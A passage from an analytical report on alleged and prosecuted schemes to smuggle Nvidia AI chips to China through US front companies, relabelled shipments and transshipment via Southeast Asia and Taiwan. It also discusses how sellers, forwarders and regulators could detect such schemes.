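Janford Realtor LLC, of Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it to buy Nvidia GPUs for China. Ho is a US citizen born in Hong Kong, and Li is a Chinese citizen who was living in California. They allegedly worked with Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen in Tampa on a student visa. The three men found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another American company, according to Gerut's *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (2025).

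The group allegedly exported 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The A100s went through Malaysia and the blocked shipments were to go through Thailand, according to StratNews Global's *U.S. Charges Four in Illegal Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Maruccia (2025) writes in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the H200s reached China, but this is probably a mistake because prosecutors are asking the court to confiscate those 50 chips.

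Some of the GPUs came from Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama. Prosecutors describe him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. They do not name the distributor, but on LinkedIn Raymond says he runs a company called Bitworks and presents it as a certified Nvidia partner. Janford paid his company about $2 million, according to Maruccia.

Prosecutors charged Raymond with conspiring to break export law and with seven counts of money laundering, rather than treating him as a seller whom Janford had fooled. If they are right, requiring distributors to question their customers would not have helped here, because Raymond already knew the answers. The check would have had to come from his own suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Bitworks bought the hardware legally through official channels.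 Those suppliers would have seen an ordinary order from a distributor, and would have learned about Janford only by asking who Raymond's customers were.

Prosecutors have traced just over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, which looks small for what the group allegedly ordered. At the mid-2024 price of about $10,000 each, the 400 A100s alone would have cost $4 million, and the blocked orders might have added about $4 million more. The A100s may have been second-hand and cheap, Janford may not yet have paid for the later orders, or investigators may have found only part of the money.

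Agents arrested all four men on 19 November 2025. Ho faces the most charges, including one for each of the four exports, and every export count carries up to 20 years in prison. No plea, verdict or sentence is known for any of the four. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) still describes the Tampa case as allegations. It also mentions that a court excluded key evidence in one of the five cases, but does not identify which.

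### ALX Solutions in California

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, allegedly exported chips through ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, near Los Angeles. The company opened shortly after the October 2022 controls, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025). Court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025) list only three employees. Geng handled the finances and Yang was the secretary. The documents do not name the chief executive.

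In 2023 ALX told Supermicro that an order worth more than $28.4 million was for a customer in Singapore, where the chips could be shipped without a licence. A US export control officer in Singapore later could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given. If the whole invoice was for eight-GPU H100 servers, at the $227,000 to $281,000 a server implied by other cases, it covered roughly 100 to 125 servers, or 800 to 1,000 GPUs. That would be at least twice as many GPUs as Janford allegedly got to China.

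Investigators found at least 21 shipments from ALX to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one of them in January 2024.

The last of these shipments, which US customs officers checked in December 2024, contained H100s and RTX 4090s under a false description. Around the time of the arrests, agents searched the company's office and seized Geng's and Yang's phones, which allegedly held messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. The Justice Department does not say whether the customs check, the missing Singapore customer or something else first drew attention to ALX.

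Nvidia told the BBC that the case shows smuggling is a "nonstarter" and that even small exporters face thorough scrutiny. But according to the complaint, a three-person company exported chips for almost three years and sent at least 20 shipments before the one that customs checked, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim.

Geng surrendered and agents arrested Yang on 2 August 2025. A magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond, and the court set Yang's detention hearing for 12 August and the arraignment for 11 September. Neither had entered a plea when the charges became public, and no later outcome is known.

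The allegations in the Tampa and ALX cases are detailed but untested. Fronts of this kind do exist. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

American front companies probably handle a smaller share of the total trade than prosecutions suggest, because US investigators have much less evidence to find when a company buys and resells the chips in Malaysia.

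### What the seller, the bank and BIS could see

Greg Kehoe, the US Attorney in charge of the Tampa case, asked "what in heaven's name" a property company was doing sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Anyone who saw the export papers could have asked the same question when the first shipment left in late 2024. Other signs were visible only to a bank or to someone who looked up an address.

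| Warning sign | Case | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| A company with a property firm's name orders data-centre GPUs | Janford | Seller |
| A new company with three known staff and no apparent website places a $28.4 million order | ALX | Seller |
| The customer named on the order is not at its address | ALX | Seller, by checking; BIS, which did check |
| A property firm with no property deals receives millions of dollars from China | Janford | Bank |
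| A property firm exports GPUs | Janford | BIS, from export filings |
| Shipment after shipment goes to freight companies and none to a user | ALX | BIS, from export filings |
| The companies that pay are not the ones that receive the goods | ALX | BIS, but only with bank records |

BIS's guidance to exporters has long included among its red flags a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

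The strongest sign of smuggling in the ALX case was the mismatch between payer and recipient, which no single party would normally notice. A bank would have seen a California computer company with customers in Hong Kong and China, which is ordinary. BIS would have seen exports to Singapore and Malaysia, which were legal if the chips stayed there. Investigators had to combine the two sets of records. BIS cannot do that for every exporter, but it could for new companies that ship controlled GPUs only to freight forwarders, since there are probably few of them.

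Sellers can't reliably identify a front company by its size or age, because plenty of honest AI start-ups are a year old, have three employees and want a lot of GPUs. Sellers can learn more by asking where the machines will run. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so if the ten supercomputers in the Tampa case were of that kind, they would have needed around 100 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 80 American homes. A genuine buyer must arrange that much power and cooling and can name the data centre. If the buyer says it is a reseller, the seller can ask the reseller's customer the same question.

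### Checking American customers

An Atlanta prosecution gives some idea of what such checks can achieve. It concerns the order for 750 servers that Gerut described, which the buyers placed in a Thai company's name. Tommy Shad English, one of the accused, signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards them. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, he then asked the seller to add his two partners to an email thread about a compliance review. The seller replied that one partner's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" for nobody from the Thai company to be copied in.

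In February the chipmaker tried to verify the user in Thailand and failed, and the sale fell through. English tried again in April with another Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that also failed. All three defendants are presumed innocent.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* links the Atlanta case to Supermicro, the company that sold to ALX. If Supermicro was the seller in both, its checks caught one false customer and missed another within about a year. The catch was partly luck, because the seller noticed the Chinese connection only after the buyer had copied it into the conversation. The chip maker's attempt to find the user is more encouraging because it did not depend on someone making a mistake.

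The signed certificate did not stop the order. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Greg Lui's company Earthmade also allegedly gave manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. Someone willing to smuggle chips will usually be willing to sign a false certificate. A more useful check is to contact the named user or data centre through details that the buyer did not supply.

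This would cost little on large orders. If a day's work by a compliance officer costs $1,000, checking the $2 million that Janford paid Raymond's company would have added 0.05% to the price. The same check would be out of proportion for a single card, so any rule would need a minimum order size, perhaps one eight-GPU server. Somebody would also have to add up purchases across sellers, because each distributor sees only its own sales to a customer. No American authority currently does this for domestic sales.

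A distributor has little reason to check its buyers unprompted, since refusing an order loses income and a rival may take it. The pressure has to come from its suppliers and the government. Nvidia and the server makers can require distributors to record where large orders end up, and can cut off those who don't. BIS could go further by requiring sellers to report domestic sales above the threshold, though that would burden thousands of legitimate purchases to find a few bad ones. Criminal charges against a distributor's owner should also make others in the trade more careful, and a conviction would have a stronger effect.

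Nvidia responded to the ALX case by saying that it sells to well-known partners who help ensure compliance. One of the accused in the Tampa case owns a company that advertises itself as an Nvidia partner. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board, according to EconoTimes. The effect on front companies will depend largely on whether the officer checks the companies that buy from Nvidia's distributors, as well as Nvidia's direct customers.

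The licence rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November makes these checks more important. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. An order like ALX's, for a supposed customer in Singapore, would now go to BIS for review. A company like Janford, headquartered in Tampa, might still qualify for the exemption, depending on how BIS treats owners and headquarters. If such companies do qualify, American fronts will be more useful to smugglers than before.

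## False labels and false shipping papers

A front company that buys GPUs in the United States needs a forwarder to ship them abroad and has to tell the US government what they are, and someone may open a box along the way. Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation that prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025, is the best-documented case of lies at all of these points. The owner of Hao Global, the front company in the case, has pleaded guilty, and two BIS agents have described under oath what investigators found in the warehouses.

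### Hao Global's orders from Lenovo

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global near Houston in 2014. The company did no business until October 2024, when Hsu began using a vacant office suite to buy Nvidia hardware, according to Covering Katy News. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that he ordered 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million, or about $22,900 a GPU.

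Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. His first order was for 60 H100 baseboards, enough for 480 GPUs, at $10.8 million. The Wire China reported in early 2026, based on court papers, that Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff the user was in the United States when the real customer was a company in Shenzhen. On 12 November he went to North Carolina to inspect the goods, then sent shipping papers that called them "Computer Servers". A logistics company took them to New York, flew them to Singapore on 25 November and then sent them to Hong Kong.

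The court papers do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. The company called the deal "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises sellers to identify the end user even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for a certificate (*DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). Hsu had supplied false certificates, so only identifying the end user could have helped.

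The second order was larger. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards costing $55.6 million, and this time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. The Wire China links Fortune Global to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, through a website registration and another company's regulatory filings. Shengda did not answer The Wire China's questions.

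BIS agents stopped the first part of this order in Atlanta on 24 February. The Wire China reports that it contained 32 baseboards, or 256 GPUs, which fits the order better than the 32 chips reported by Covering Katy News. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. It isn't clear how the agents identified it.

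Only 18 days later, Hao Global arranged to collect more GPUs from its supplier's distribution centre. BIS may not have warned the supplier, or may have let the orders continue to see where the goods went.

### Who files an export declaration and who checks it

Exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment that needs a licence or is worth $2,500 or more. They can file it themselves or authorise an agent, such as a freight forwarder, to do so. The declaration goes into a system run by US Customs and Border Protection, according to BIS agent Christopher O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), an affidavit against one of the men charged in the Houston case.

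The declaration describes the goods and gives their value, recipient and final destination. It also has a field for the control code, which identifies the goods' entry on the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. For example, an H200 baseboard has the code 4A090.a and needs a licence for China. Most ordinary goods don't need a licence, so their exporter can declare "no license required".

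The exporter or its agent chooses the code on the declaration. The system that receives the declaration can check only whether its entries are complete and agree with one another. If an H200 baseboard is declared as an adapter that needs no licence and is going to Canada, the entries are consistent, and somebody has to open the box to find the baseboard. Officers choose boxes partly from the declarations, so a false description removes the apparent need for a licence and also makes an inspection less likely.

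O'Neill gives no figure for how often officers compare contents with declarations. If they opened 1% of outbound shipments at random, a smuggler who sent five loads would have a 95% chance of getting all five through. Even at 10%, the chance would be 59%. Knowingly filing a false declaration is a federal crime, but that does little to deter someone who is already smuggling.

### The SANDKYAN labels

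The GPUs that Hao Global collected in March 2025 went to a New York warehouse belonging to an American logistics company that was working for a logistics company in China. The American company's orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork normally includes. Whenever goods arrived, the Chinese company sent "engineers" to test them.

O'Neill alleges that Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, hired these engineers to cover Nvidia's labels with new ones. Gong is a former IBM engineer whose company provides IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. The new labels carried the brand name SANDKYAN, and agents who searched for it online found no such company.

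Gong allegedly arranged the work in a group chat of 20 to 30 people, with a name that translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One of the engineers told agents that he had done four or five jobs for cash or cheques, using Gong's car. He had seen videos explaining that such products could not go to China, and suspected that the work "was not a good thing". On 29 April the group reported finishing 60 units. If these were baseboards, as O'Neill thinks, they held 480 GPUs, as many as Hsu's first load.

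The false labels protected the smugglers if an officer opened a box. An officer who saw Nvidia's name on goods declared as "adapters" would know at once that the papers were wrong, but with the name covered, the officer would have to recognise the board. Hsu's loads seem to have been relabelled only after the Atlanta stop. In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department alleges that the defendants went further and staged bogus equipment to pass audits.

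From 12 March until at least 13 May, a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards". It claimed that no licence was required, left the control code blank and gave an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. The Canadian filings listed a Colorado company as the exporter. When agents went to its address, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of it. The contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

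At least one load of "adapters" was declared directly for Hong Kong, in mid-March papers that list 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" for the Hong Kong logistics company. O'Neill believes they were Nvidia GPUs, but he infers this from the description, and no agent saw inside the boxes. At the price Hsu was paying Lenovo, 23 baseboards would have been worth about $4.3 million. Declaring that value would have been absurd for 23 adapters, while a false value would not have matched what the buyer paid.

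### The undercover agent and the $1 million payment

Around 10 May 2025, agents already investigating the network received information that pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. O'Neill does not name the source. The same day, agents interviewed a representative of the American logistics company, who said 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. Two engineers were due on 12 May.

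An undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse that day and watched the engineers attaching SANDKYAN labels. One of them told him in Mandarin that they were doing it for "export purposes" and said they should not discuss what the export problems were. On 13 May agents removed all the GPUs without telling the owners, who concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them.

*Criminal Complaint* (2025), an affidavit against Benlin Yuan by another BIS agent, Tyler Fox, describes what happened next. On 20 May the undercover agent contacted a man who said he had arranged a lawyer's letter demanding the goods. They agreed on $1 million for the return of the goods. The man asked the agent to write a fictitious invoice so that an American company could justify the payment, and insisted on an inspection first.

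Yuan allegedly organised the inspection. He runs Asiacom Americas, a Virginia data-centre services company owned by a Beijing firm whose clients include Alibaba and Tencent. Fox alleges that Yuan sent six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees, and agreed to tell them not to reveal where the goods were going.

On 27 May undercover agents watched the inspectors open every box. The inspectors had brought instructions with photographs of Nvidia's labels and of Nvidia baseboards relabelled as SANDKYAN. The photographs are strong evidence that whoever prepared the instructions knew the SANDKYAN labels hid Nvidia products. After the inspection, the $1 million, about 3% of the goods' value, arrived in a Houston bank account that the US government had set up. The agent said it was too late in the day to load the goods. When three lorries came for them the next morning, 28 May, BIS agents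 openly detained everything and moved it to government storage.

BIS valued the goods at about $30.3 million. Its list has 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards, 31 Supermicro servers, 14 boxes of ten H200s and 23 baseboards whose model the agents couldn't determine because of the changed labels. The inspectors sorted the goods differently, but their list also adds up to 179 items. The goods contained roughly 1,030 to 1,460 GPUs, depending on what was in the servers and the unidentified baseboards.

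Much of this hardware may have had nothing to do with Hsu. The few papers in the warehouse pointed to a retailer in Massachusetts and to an Australian company's purchase of 100 H200s. Another group chat, which the smugglers used after the goods disappeared, was titled "New York Equipment Label Changing Service" in translation. Gong's group may therefore have been selling a relabelling service to buyers with different American suppliers.

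### Papers written after the seizure

After the seizure, Yuan's colleagues tried to construct a sales history that would persuade BIS to release the goods. In one document, which Fox quotes in translation, they admitted that the supposed owner, a second Colorado company, was a shell that could not stand up to scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. Yuan allegedly replied that some papers would have the wrong dates if his own company now posed as the customer, and asked whether this would not be "quite obvious".

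Yuan's contacts in China wanted the Nvidia labels on a separate batch of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, replaced with false ones. On 28 May, an Asiacom employee who had agreed to help investigators told them that Nvidia boxes were in the company's Virginia office. Yuan allegedly objected to the false labels because they would look suspicious, so the employee only removed the originals, which he gave to agents.

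Agents followed the boxes to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. By then somebody had labelled them "contactor controllers" (a contactor is a heavy electrical switch), and the packing slip listed a company in Germany. The same employee of the Shenzhen technology company whose name appeared on the Canadian shipments had registered the German firm.

The agents visited the warehouse on 3 June. By 6 June the shipment had a new forwarder and new papers listing a company in Taiwan as the recipient. BIS detained the shipment that day, and agents opened the boxes on 10 June. The new papers did not mislead the agents, who knew from the employee what was in the boxes.

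### Hsu's guilty plea and the charges against Gong and Yuan

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge. He agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence. The court set sentencing for 18 February 2026, but no sentence is known as of early December.

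Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. No verdict is known. Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20. The Justice Department says that the two men "independently conspired" with companies in Hong Kong and China, so Hsu's plea does not prove the case against either of them. The evidence for the relabelling is good, because an undercover agent watched it happen. What Gong and Yuan knew and intended is less certain, and the evidence for it is mainly translated messages and two witnesses' statements to investigators.

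The $160 million figure that prosecutors often use to describe the scheme includes chips that never left the country. Hao Global paid its supplier $53 million, according to Covering Katy News, and Click2Houston reports that about $50 million of restricted technology reached China. At the average price of Hsu's orders, $50 million would buy about 2,200 GPUs, more than five times the 400 A100s that the Tampa group allegedly exported. The $50 million estimate is close to the amount that Hao Global received from China, so investigators may have based it on payments rather than shipments.

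If the estimate is right, Hsu's first load accounts for only 480 of the 2,200 chips. The Wire China describes the Atlanta load as his second attempt, so most of the chips that reached China probably left after BIS had stopped one of his shipments.

### The investigation of Apex Logistics

In Houston, the false descriptions seem to have come from the forwarder's customers. A newer investigation concerns codes that a forwarder's own staff may have chosen. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that BIS is investigating whether Apex Logistics moved Supermicro servers in breach of US controls (carried in Business Standard as *US probes Singapore-based Apex Logistics over alleged Nvidia chip smuggling*). No charges against Apex are known. If the US government acts, this may be the first case against a transport company over smuggled AI chips.

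Apex started in Shanghai in 2001, now has its headquarters in Singapore, and calls itself China's leading air freight forwarder in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Singapore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe into alleged smuggling*. The Swiss logistics group Kuehne+Nagel bought a majority stake in Apex in 2021 and the rest in October 2025.

Bloomberg's sources said the servers went from Taiwan to the United States, then to another Asian country, then to Hong Kong, and then by road to mainland China. Investigators are focusing on the flights from the United States to Southeast Asia, the part of the route that requires a US export declaration. Apex worked for the companies that had bought the servers, and it had no direct dealings with Supermicro.

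The investigation covers 47 shipments from 2024. A person familiar with Apex's response said that two employees had labelled every shipment with a code for goods outside US export controls, and that both left soon after the company learned of the inquiry. This account calls for some caution because it suits Apex to blame people who have left. The same person said that Apex also relied on codes from its customers, so the two employees may have copied those codes.

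Apex says it is cooperating fully and refers to "a small number of shipments". But shipments in other smuggling cases have contained 50 to 60 servers each. If all 47 shipments were that size and each server had eight GPUs, Apex would have moved roughly 19,000 to 23,000 GPUs, around ten times the estimate for Hao Global. Nobody has published the real number, and some of the shipments may have contained no restricted chips.

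Inspectors would also have had many more opportunities to catch one of the 47 shipments than one of Hsu's few loads. But if they had opened 1% of shipments at random, there would have been a 62% chance that they opened none of the 47.

### What inspectors, forwarders and informants can detect

The declarations for adapters had been in the government's system for two months before the tip. When agents searched the New York shipping company's filings in May 2025, they found the whole series, with the same odd descriptions and blank control code. BIS could run such searches routinely. Many ordinary goods need no licence, so a blank code alone means little, but few exporters who leave it blank would also have a shared office for an address and a contact in Shenzhen. Officers could visit those exporters' addresses and open their next shipments.

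BIS would need staff to do this. In a report that CyberScoop cites, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the bureau as chronically short of resources. He notes that one shipment of high-end chips cost more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

Officers who open a box need to recognise what is inside. BIS could not identify the model of 23 baseboards in its own custody because they carried SANDKYAN labels. Photographs of bare Nvidia boards would help an airport officer see that a box does not contain adapters, which is enough reason to hold it until a specialist arrives.

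A forwarder knows more than customs does before the goods leave. The New York shipping company knew that somebody in Hong Kong was directing shipments to Canada in the name of a Colorado firm, and the import warehouse knew it was holding an export. Both could see that something was unusual without opening a box, but a forwarder, like a distributor, has little reason to question a paying customer. The Apex investigation may change that. One of Bloomberg's sources said Apex has tightened its compliance procedures since the inquiry began. Stricter procedures would help less if the forwarder's own staff were choosing false codes, unless somebody else in the company reviewed them.

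The tip of 10 May was the turning point because the representative of the American logistics company had seen the goods while they still had Nvidia's name on them, which no declaration or later inspection could have shown. Declarations for adapters had gone through for 59 days, but agents removed $30 million of hardware within three days of the tip. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling and favours paying whistleblowers, told The Wire China that somebody had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart".

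Smugglers who move baseboards by the pallet have to involve many people who could inform on them. Besides the 20 to 30 members of the labelling chat, this network used warehouse staff, lorry drivers and six inspectors. Most of them were in the United States, where agents could question them in person.

Agents could get more tips by visiting small warehouses and forwarders around the main cargo airports, if they left a phone number that a Mandarin speaker answered. But smugglers may hear of the visits. The papers for the 85 A100s changed within three days of the agents' visit, and without the informant in Virginia, BIS might well have lost track of the chips.

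## Resale to China through Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Before November 2026, sending Nvidia servers to Malaysia or Singapore usually required no US licence. An exporter smuggling them to China could therefore declare them as Nvidia servers and needed to lie only about who would use them.

Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. For example, a company orders servers and names a user in Kuala Lumpur. The crate's contents match their description, so an officer who opened it at the American airport would find nothing out of place. After the servers arrive, a local company or freight forwarder sends them on to Hong Kong or mainland China. If the exporter planned this from the start, the first flight is already an illegal export to China under US law.

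### Earthmade Computer

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles allege that Greg Lui moved more than $300 million of servers this way in 2023 and 2024. Lui owns Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, California, and his alleged customers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

The 27 H100 servers that Lui allegedly ordered for $7.6 million are the best-documented part of the case. A packing list shows they were shipped from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China, the Los Angeles Times reports. Prosecutors need evidence like this email because the packing list covers only the flight to Malaysia.

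The sender's reason for telling an official this is unclear. Malaysia did not require permits for AI chips at the time, so the sender may have seen no risk in it. If the email dates from the period of the alleged scheme, a Malaysian official knew about the diversion more than a year and a half before the American indictment. It is also unclear whether the official told anyone.

In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, while ALX's money came from Hong Kong and mainland China. Earthmade's bank would have seen payments arriving from the country where the servers were going. But the payers were unusual, because shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and do not buy them.

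At the price of the 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 1,070 machines with some 8,500 GPUs, nearly four times the estimate for Hao Global's exports to China. The true number could be higher because some of the servers allegedly held A100s, which cost less.

Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate export law, outbound smuggling and conspiring to launder money. He faces up to 20 years in prison, and the charges are unproven.

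### Singapore's fraud charges

Earthmade allegedly lied from California about customers in Southeast Asia, while in Singapore's largest chip case the customer companies themselves were accused of lying. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025).

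Singapore's inquiry began with an anonymous tip. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, said that the servers came from Dell and Supermicro, might contain Nvidia chips, and had gone on to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had stayed there, and Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (Gao and Hawkins 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*).

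Most of the charges concern the Aperia Group, three related companies in Singapore. Prosecutors allege that its chief executive, Alan Wei, its finance chief, Jenny Lim, and its head of sales, Aaron Woon, falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The alleged lies ran from November 2023 to February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

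Li Ming, a Chinese citizen, faces separate charges. He allegedly told Supermicro twice in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to others. He also allegedly posed as an employee of the company, which investigators found he controlled.

In March 2025 prosecutors told a court that the Singapore server fraud case involved $390 million of transactions (Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025)). On 13 November 2026 police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies where he held senior posts. The companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, for more than $100 million in total, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*.

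If the total was close to $100 million, the 917 servers averaged about $109,000 each, less than half what an eight-GPU H100 server cost in the American cases. Many of them may therefore have held fewer or weaker chips. The Singaporean authorities are also cautious, saying only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. At H100 server prices, $390 million would have bought at least 11,000 GPUs, but the actual number was probably lower.

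The case became public during an American inquiry into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. No public evidence connects Aperia's servers to DeepSeek. Buyers in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, which contributed to the suspicion of Singapore, but the figure is misleading because companies often pay through a Singapore office for hardware that they install elsewhere. Singapore's government said that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

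Wei also faces money laundering charges. One concerns a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which prosecutors allege he bought partly with S$38 million from the fraud. His lawyers said in July that he and the Aperia companies would contest every charge, and pointed to "regulatory flux" in rules that span several countries (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*). Changing export rules might excuse a mistake about whether a shipment needed a licence, but they are a weaker defence against the charge of lying about who would use the servers.

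No trial verdict is known for any of the five people or six companies. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### Taiwan's Keelung indictment

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 Supermicro servers with B300 GPUs. They allege that 74 of the servers, or 592 GPUs at eight per server, reached China. Many of the accused, including a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch, worked for companies that were supposed to keep such servers out of China.

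Nvidia and Supermicro sell these servers only to buyers on an approved list, and forbid resale. Buyers must document who will use the servers, and for orders of more than eight, Nvidia and Supermicro staff must inspect the site. A reseller called Flying Tiger got onto the list by undisclosed means and claimed it would install the servers at Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-centre company (Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026)).

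Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 B300 servers, and prosecutors allege that the accused knew this. If each server draws about 14 kilowatts, the order needed about 1.8 megawatts, excluding cooling. According to TNW (2026), the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, allegedly took unsuspecting colleagues to the data centre and then reported the inspection as complete. A written statement from Chief Telecom's power supplier would have been harder to fake than a visit.

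The servers left Taiwan by several routes:

| Route | Servers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | Reached China |
| Direct from Taiwan | 16 | Reached China |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | Reached China |
| Declared for a company in Japan | 56 | Taiwanese customs stopped them |

*Nine indicted over AI server exports*, by Lee and Blanchard, reports that customs officers noticed irregularities in the last group but does not describe them. Some of the accused had set up a company in Japan to receive servers, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

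The person in charge of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, allegedly made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 each. TNW puts the price of a B300 server in China at around $1 million, nearly double the American price. The alleged proceeds per server are more than half the difference between the two prices, leaving a large share for the other people involved.

Eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and forgery. The ninth allegedly issued false invoices to hide where the money went. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the accused, including Chang. Supermicro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities.

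### Charging the lie or the export

The three governments charged similar conduct as different crimes, because only the United States treated the shipment to China as an offence in itself.

| Case | Main charge | What prosecutors have to prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade, United States | Conspiracy to violate export law | Lui wilfully joined a plan to export the servers to China without a licence | 20 years |
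| Aperia, Singapore | Fraud by false representation | The accused dishonestly misled suppliers about the end user | 20 years |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Breach of trust and forgery | The accused betrayed a company's trust or used false documents | 5 years |

Charging fraud lets prosecutors in Singapore use the buyer's emails to Dell or Supermicro without having to find out where the servers went. The case went ahead even though Shanmugam could not say whether Malaysia was the final destination. American prosecutors have to link a shipment to China, which is hard when the evidence is in Malaysia.

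Singapore can also charge later buyers. If Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, they are the benefits of a crime, and a company that buys them with reasonable grounds to know this commits an offence. Shi faces 41 charges on this basis, one for each purchase, although nobody accuses him of lying to a supplier.

The weakness of Singapore's prosecutions is that they depend on the buyer having lied to the supplier. If a distributor never asks who will use its servers, a Singaporean company can buy them and send them to Shanghai without deceiving anyone. This breaks US law but may not break Singapore's. Better questions from suppliers therefore screen out some buyers and lead others to give false answers, which Singapore can prosecute.

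American prosecutors can't simply take over such cases either, because they need the accused in their custody. Lui was in California, but a former manager of Supermicro's Taiwan branch, whom US prosecutors have charged in the separate case over an alleged sham buyer, lives in Taiwan and remains at large, according to EconoTimes.

Singapore's police and prosecutors asked American authorities for records several times from July 2025 while investigating a controller of Megaspeed, a data-centre company. Singapore's home affairs ministry said that it received little and that the evidence was insufficient to establish an offence (HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*). This is only Singapore's account, but the United States can hardly expect transit countries to build cases on records it does not share.

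### Permits in Malaysia and plans in Taiwan

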